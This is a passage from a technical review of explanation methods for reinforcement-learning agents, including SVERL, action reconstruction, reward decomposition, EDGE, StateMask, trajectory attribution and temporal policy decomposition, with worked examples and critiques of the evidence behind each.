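The two columns are not directly comparable, because behaviour scores are in units of probability and outcome scores are in units of return. But the outcome loss rises almost fivefold, while the range of possible returns grows only from 7 to 11 points. Some loss is unavoidable when features interact, since a sum of separate scores can't capture an interaction. The rise could also mean that the models fit less well in larger games. The researchers trained the outcome model for a fixed number of updates because its loss doesn't settle, and they don't prove that it converges.

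*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* gives one behaviour explanation for the 36-feature game. The code has four letters from A, B and C, and the agent is about to make its fifth guess, CCCB. The second, third and fourth guesses have the most influence on this choice, and the first has almost none. As with the Taxi coordinates, the scores seemed to make sense to the people who produced them, and the paper presents the agent's strategy as sensible, calling the first guess "now-redundant". But the first guess is still needed under the rules of the game, because guesses two to four leave two possible codes, CCCB and CCBC, and the clue from the first guess (AACA) rules out CCBC. The first guess may score low because the agent's later guesses depend on that clue and so carry the same information, or the approximation may be wrong.

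### What SVERL needs from the environment

All of these examples have features that mean something to a person, such as a coordinate, a clue or a numbered square. An Atari frame has thousands of pixels, and a score for one pixel's effect on the return would mean very little. Beechey and colleagues suggest scoring groups of features instead, with groupShapley. Someone then has to decide which pixels belong together, much as Iyer and colleagues had to supply templates for the objects in Ms. Pac-Man.

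The local calculation would also be difficult to interpret in a video game, because it hides a feature in one exact state, which may last for a single frame. If the ball in Pong disappears for one frame and then returns, the agent will usually recover. The ball could therefore have an outcome score near zero at every moment of a rally, even if the agent could not win the rally without seeing it. The global calculation avoids this by hiding the ball permanently, but its score doesn't show when the ball mattered. One could hide the ball for a second or two instead, but this would require a new characteristic function.

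A related problem is estimating which states fit a partial observation. In Mastermind, one can search stored games for boards with the same clues. In a driving task, an exact speed may occur only once in the data, so any set of known features that includes the speed matches just one state. If every feature is like this, any one of them identifies the state, and the Shapley formula gives them all the same score, whatever the policy actually uses. For instance, if the probability of braking is 0.9 in this state and 0.4 on average, each of five features gets a fifth of the difference, or 0.1.

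A learned behaviour model avoids this extreme result because it treats similar speeds alike, but the scores then depend on how the model generalises between them. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that stored experience is sparse in continuous spaces and proposes learning a separate model of which states the agent visits. The paper's theory extends to continuous actions, but its experiments use only discrete ones.

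None of the SVERL papers reports a study with people, although the FastSVERL paper calls such studies essential. In a simple study based on the Taxi mistake, researchers could show some participants the correct scores and others the same scores with two features swapped, then ask both groups to predict how the taxi would perform with one of those features hidden. If both groups predicted equally well, the scores would not be helping them understand the agent.

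## Explanations that take the whole trajectory as their unit

SVERL accounts for what an agent does until the end of an episode, but it still assigns scores to the features of a state. Other methods score or label something else, and they address different criticisms of how attribution handles sequential decisions, though the first method discussed below addresses hardly any of them.

### Reconstructing the agent's choice

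*Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) argues that ordinary attribution explains only the action an agent took. In Pac-Man, it may show which pellets raised the score for going west, but not why the agent preferred west to north, or what it will do in a given state. People fill this gap with their own knowledge of the game, inferring from a highlighted pellet that Pac-Man is about to eat it. Atrey and colleagues had shown that such inferences are unreliable.

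Chen and colleagues therefore label each feature with an action, an approach they call behaviour-level attribution. They use an existing attribution method to score the feature once for every available action, and the highest-scoring action becomes the label. For example, if hiding a pellet lowers the probability of going west by 0.10 and of going north by 0.02, the pellet's label is "west".

The reconstruction then predicts the agent's action by a vote among the features' labels. If three nearby pellets are labeled "west" and two are labeled "north", it predicts that the agent will go west. One version counts only the features within a distance λ of the agent. Another counts every feature but weights its vote by e^(−r²), where r is its distance from the agent. Agreement is the percentage of frames in which the prediction matches the agent's action.

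Chen and colleagues tested a simplified Pac-Man, whose input lists the positions of objects, and three Atari games. These are the agreement scores for the first version, in per cent:

| Game | Hiding one feature at a time | SARFA | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Pac-Man | 66 | 52 | 28 | 28 | 30 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 40 | 34 | 33 | 38 | 32 |
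| Space Invaders | 34 | 35 | 38 | 29 | 27 |
| Breakout | 46 | 34 | 44 | 30 | 38 |

Hiding one feature at a time did best in three of the four games. In simplified Pac-Man, the gradient methods did little better than the 25% expected from guessing randomly among four moves. No method reached 50% in the Atari games. The scores are also inflated because they use the value of λ that gave the highest agreement.

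The metric is useful because it replaces an observer's opinion with a prediction that can be wrong. But it checks each frame separately, so it captures little about sequence. The Atari agents were the recurrent A3C agents that Greydanus and colleagues had trained, but the votes come only from objects on the current screen and don't account for the agents' memory.

Giving less weight to distant objects may make the problem worse. Chen and colleagues confirmed that hiding distant features in Pac-Man rarely changed the agent's choice. But in Gajcin and Dusparic's key-and-lock game, the agent may step right because of a distant lock, which this rule would give less weight. λ is also a distance on the board, not a time, although Chen and colleagues interpret its best value as "how far an agent sees into the future".

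### Splitting a Q-value by type of reward

Reward decomposition, the source of the reward bars in Anderson and colleagues' experiment, divides a Q-value into separate totals for different types of reward.

Suppose two driving agents are behind a slow car, with a lorry approaching from the rear. Each agent has a Q-value of 7 for overtaking and 6 for staying behind. Their designers split the reward into progress and safety:

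| Agent | Action | Progress | Safety | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Overtake | 10 | −3 | 7 |
| A | Stay behind | 7 | −1 | 6 |
| B | Overtake | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| B | Stay behind | 9 | −3 | 6 |

Both agents overtake by the same margin. Agent A accepts more danger for more progress, while agent B gives up some progress because staying behind has a worse safety value. A pixel map of the total Q-value might highlight the slow car for both agents. Even a perfectly accurate map couldn't show that they overtake for opposite reasons, because it doesn't separate progress from safety.

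In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) found that HRA, an earlier method for learning such totals, could produce misleading ones. HRA updates the estimate for each reward type using the next action that would be best for that type alone, but an agent can take only one action at a time. If speeding up is best for progress and braking is best for safety, HRA's total describes a future in which the agent does both.

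Their own algorithm, drQ, first finds the next action with the highest total and then uses that action to update every reward type:

a⁺ = the action a′ with the largest Σ_c Q_c(s′, a′)

Q_c(s, a) moves towards r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺)

Here r_c is the reward of type c that the agent has just received. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that each estimate converges to the correct value for the best policy if the values are stored in a table and the agent has enough experience of every action. The proof doesn't cover the neural-network version, drDQN.

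drDQN was tested in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure, where the correct values can be calculated. Its average error fell almost to zero, while HRA's remained large. The separate totals also showed why the HRA agent, in the square below the treasure, kept walking into a wall instead of going up. Its estimate for gold was high for every action except going up, because taking the treasure would end the episode and leave no chance to collect gold.

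A third method in the comparison, drSARSA, learns the values of a policy that still explores at random. Its totals can therefore include the results of random actions that the finished agent wouldn't take. The agent in Anderson and colleagues' experiment had a similar flaw, with large penalties for harming its own side.

To explain a choice between two actions, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract one action's total for each reward type from the other's. For agent A, overtaking has an advantage of 3 in progress and a disadvantage of 2 in safety. When there are many reward types, they shorten the list to a minimal sufficient explanation. Suppose the differences are +5, +4, +1, −6 and −1. The disadvantages add up to 7, so the two largest advantages, 5 and 4, are enough to outweigh them. The explanation then adds the smallest set of disadvantages that makes both advantages necessary. The −6 is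 enough, because neither advantage alone outweighs it. The shortened list is +5, +4 and −6.

Reward decomposition answers the complaint that a value estimate hides what an agent expects to gain or lose, but it doesn't show when the agent expects those gains or losses. Agent A's 10 for progress could come in the next second or over the next minute. Someone also has to define the reward types beforehand. For Lunar Lander, Juozapaitis and colleagues used eight, including fuel for the main engine, fuel for the side engines and the penalty for crashing. Pong rewards only points, so the obvious split is into points won and points lost, which would explain little about a particular paddle movement.

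An agent trained on a single total reward also needs further training to estimate a separate value for each component of that reward. The original method applies to agents that learn Q-values, but *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the idea to a broad class of actor-critic algorithms.

### Finding the moments that decided the result

Someone who wants to know why an agent lost a game may care less about the pixels in any one frame than about which moments cost it the game. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, try to find those moments from recorded episodes, without access to the agent's network. EDGE works in three stages:

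1. A recurrent network converts each step's state and action into a list of numbers. The list for the last step also provides a summary of the whole episode.
2. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar inputs similar outputs, assigns a value to each step. It takes into account how similar the steps are and how similar their episodes are.
3. A linear regression predicts the episode's final reward from these values. The weight on each step is that step's importance.

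In the main version of EDGE, these weights are the same for every episode. Step 50 therefore has the same importance in every game of Pong, whether or not the ball is near the paddle. This can work if an agent's games follow a similar timetable, but it explains unusual games poorly. Guo and colleagues also describe a version whose weights vary between episodes.

The test of EDGE takes the longest unbroken run of steps among those EDGE ranks highest. It replays the game up to that run, replaces the agent's actions with random ones until the run ends, and then lets the agent finish. If those steps mattered, the result should change a lot. Unlike the insertion and deletion tests for saliency maps, this test lets the game continue, so it measures an effect on the game's result.

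They also used EDGE to find 30 steps that were important across many winning episodes, then forced the agent to act randomly at those steps in new games. Its win rate in Pong fell by 65.5 percentage points, compared with 30.3 for the next-best method. In two simulated robot contests, however, EDGE's lead was only one or two points, which is within the variation between runs. The published comparison doesn't include 30 steps chosen at random, so it doesn't show how much any of the methods improves on chance.

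EDGE has to predict the final reward, and any mistake in that prediction affects its scores. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by experimenting on the agent during play. It trains a second policy, the mask, that decides at each step whether to keep the agent's action or replace it with a random one. The mask is trained to keep the agent's average total reward close to its original level while randomising as many steps as possible. Without the second aim, the mask could succeed by never replacing an action.

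In Pong, for instance, the agent can move at random for a while just after hitting the ball without affecting the point, but a random move as the ball comes back may lose the point. A step's importance is therefore the probability that the mask keeps the agent's action instead of replacing it with a random one. Over ten environments, the masked agents' total reward differed from the original agents' by 5.2% on average and by 15.0% at most.

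Cheng and colleagues repeated the attack on new games, this time randomising 10% of the steps. These are the changes in win rate, in percentage points:

| Game | Steps with the highest state value | EDGE | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −0.4 | −63.0 | −84.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass (simulated robots) | −14.8 | −2.6 | −35.9 |
| Connect 4 | −26.3 | −33.3 | −35.4 |
| DouDizhu (a card game) | −18.6 | −0.3 | −29.9 |
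| StarCraft II | −77.3 | −70.0 | −83.0 |

Randomising the steps with the highest state value had almost no effect in Pong, probably because the agent is already winning the point at those steps.

StateMask did best in every game, though its lead over EDGE in Connect 4 is within the variation between runs. The figures for EDGE warrant some caution because its original paper reports that the attack on You-Shall-Not-Pass reduced the win rate by 35.1 points, compared with 2.6 in the published comparison. The two attacks selected different numbers of steps, which may explain the gap, but the comparison doesn't discuss it, even though three researchers worked on both papers.

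Cheng and colleagues also asked 41 people which explanation of a robot game best matched their intuition. For a near-optimal agent, 71% chose StateMask. The question measured which explanation people preferred, but didn't test how well they understood the agent.

Both methods address the complaint that single-step explanations ignore effects on the return, but they score steps, not features. StateMask might identify the moment before a collision as critical without showing whether the agent was responding to the other car or to the edge of the road. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the mask may also randomise a good move and a bad move whose effects cancel out, because it only has to preserve the total reward. Similarly, if an agent has two chances to avoid a crash and needs only one, the mask can protect either, and the choice may be arbitrary.

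StateMask would not find the light in the corridor example either, because it changes only the agent's action at step 0, not the agent's observation.

A related method, HXP, can measure a step's importance to outcomes other than the final reward. But as *Backward explanations via redefinition of predicates* (2024) explains, HXP needs the environment's transition function, which gives the probability of each next state. EDGE doesn't need this function, but it has to learn to predict the final reward.

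### Tracing a decision to the agent's training

An agent's past also includes the experience it learned from. Data attribution, developed for supervised learning, looks for the training examples responsible for a model's output. In reinforcement learning, the natural unit is a whole trajectory, because the effect of one step often depends on the steps around it.

*TREX* (2026), which develops trajectory explanations for agents with several objectives, describes one such method. The method removes some trajectories from the training data, trains a smaller policy on the rest and attributes any change in behaviour to the missing trajectories, then repeats this with others.

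Suppose a delivery robot learned from 100 recorded trips, in ten of which a robot fell on a ramp, and it now avoids that ramp. If a policy trained on the other 90 trips takes the ramp, the ten falls are a plausible cause of the avoidance. A saliency map might highlight the ramp, but it could not trace the avoidance to the falls, because they are not in the image.

Deshmukh and colleagues proposed this kind of explanation in 2023. *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (2024), a reproducibility study, set out to re-test four of their claims:

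- Removing important trajectories from the training data does not raise the estimated value of the initial state, and may lower it.
- Trajectories form clusters that correspond to high-level behaviours.
- Trajectories far from the current state can influence a decision.
- People may be able to identify which trajectories influenced a decision.

The third claim is the most relevant to sequential decisions, because a method that uses only the current state cannot find a distant cause in training. The first claim is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing almost any useful data can make an agent worse. A fair test would also remove the same number of trajectories at random.

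Another problem with retraining is that two policies trained on the same data can differ by chance. Separating this variation from the effect of the data requires training several policies for each set of removed trajectories, which multiplies the computation. The method also suits a fixed collection of recordings better than an agent that gathers its own experience, because an agent that had never fallen on the ramp would have behaved differently afterwards and so collected different training data.

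*Know your Trajectory* (2025) avoids retraining by ranking recorded trajectories. It scores their states by how much the Q-values depend on the choice of action and by how closely the state relates to the goal. The ranking worked well on a mix of good and poor runs from an agent that was still learning. It was less informative for a fully trained agent, whose runs were nearly all equally good. Such a ranking also identifies good behaviour without showing which experience caused it.

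### Forecasting when rewards and events will occur

Reward decomposition splits an agent's expected reward by type but doesn't show when the agent expects to receive it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that estimates the expected outcome at each later time step, given a state and a first action. If the outcome is an event, such as a taxi collecting its passenger, the estimate is the probability that the event happens at exactly that step.

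An ordinary Q-value is the discounted sum of such forecasts, with reward as the outcome:

Q(s, a) = O₀(s, a) + γO₁(s, a) + γ²O₂(s, a) + …

To learn the forecasts, Ruggeri and colleagues train a series of value functions that stop after different numbers of steps. Each learns from the estimate for a period one step shorter. Subtracting neighbouring totals and removing the discount gives the forecast for a single step:

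Oₕ = (Qₕ − Qₕ₋₁) / γʰ

Here Qₕ is the discounted total up to and including step h. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the totals for collecting a passenger are 0 at step 0, 0.09 at step 1 and 0.495 at step 2. The probability of collecting the passenger at step 2 is (0.495 − 0.09) / 0.81 = 0.5.

Temporal policy decomposition can learn from exploratory play, so it can forecast what would follow an action the agent didn't choose. An earlier method by van der Waa and colleagues compared the agent's most likely future with one a person had expected, but it needed a complete model of the environment. Temporal policy decomposition doesn't need a model, although it requires further learning for each kind of event.

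Ruggeri and colleagues tested it on a version of Taxi with fuel and traffic. Each attempted move uses one unit of fuel and has a 10% chance of failing. With 10 units of fuel, the forecast showed the taxi most likely collecting the passenger at steps 4 to 5 and delivering them at steps 9 to 10. With 9 units, it showed the taxi refuelling first and collecting the passenger from step 18 onwards. A saliency map might highlight the fuel reading in both states, but it wouldn't show that with one unit less, the taxi goes to the petrol station first instead of directly to the passenger.

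The forecasts were accurate on average. For the agent's chosen actions, the mean squared errors were all below 0.0005, so a typical error in a probability was about 0.02 or less. But most events are very unlikely at most steps, which makes a low average error easier to achieve. The largest errors ranged from 0.12 to 0.28 for chosen actions and from 0.21 to 0.78 for the others. An error of 0.78 could reverse the explanation of why the agent didn't choose another action, although Ruggeri and colleagues describe their predictions as accurate for all actions.

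The test environment also had only about a thousand states, and the paper leaves continuous problems for future work. Errors are probably harder to detect in larger environments, where nobody can calculate the correct forecasts.

Even a correct forecast is an average over many possible futures. If the chart shows a 0.5 probability of refuelling at one step and a 0.5 probability of delivery at a later one, the two events could belong to the same route or to alternative routes. The forecast also doesn't show which features of the state led to it. People may not find such forecasts easy to use either. In Towers and colleagues' experiment, those who saw reward forecasts usually misidentified the agent's goal.

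### Combining these methods with saliency maps

Saliency maps can supply some of the missing information about features. The simplest way to combine the two is to choose the important steps with StateMask or EDGE and then compute a map for each. This is similar to adding maps to a strategy summary, except that it selects steps by their effect on the result instead of by the agent's Q-values.

With reward decomposition, one can compute a map for each reward type. Suppose hiding the lorry from driving agent B improves the safety value of staying behind from −3 to −1. The Q-value of staying behind then rises from 6 to 8, while that of overtaking remains 7, so the agent would stay. A map of the Q-value for overtaking would give the lorry a score of zero, because hiding it doesn't change that value. A map of the difference in safety between the two actions would give it 2. The explanation is then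 that agent B overtakes because the lorry makes staying behind more dangerous.

Forecasts allow a similar combination. *Explaining An Agent's Future Beliefs Through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* describes a way to measure how much an input feature affects the reward expected at different times in the future. In Ms. Pac-Man, for instance, a pellet might affect the reward expected in two steps and a ghost the reward expected in 20. According to the paper, existing DQN agents for Atari games can produce these forecasts after only some retraining, with little effect on how well they play.

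Saulières lists six works that combine reward decomposition with other methods. One of them, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), adds reward bars to strategy summaries. It reports that HRA learned about as well as ordinary training in a driving environment, but this doesn't establish that the bars are accurate, since HRA's separate totals can be wrong even when the agent plays well.

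Anderson and colleagues found that combining methods can also give people more information than they can use. A minimal sufficient explanation could reduce the number of reward types that need saliency maps, and StateMask could reduce the number of steps that need them.

An ordinary saliency map of the critical step would still miss a cause that the agent remembers from earlier. In the corridor, StateMask should identify the turn at step 10 as critical. A method that attributes decisions to earlier frames, such as TimeSHAP, could then connect that turn to the light at step 0.
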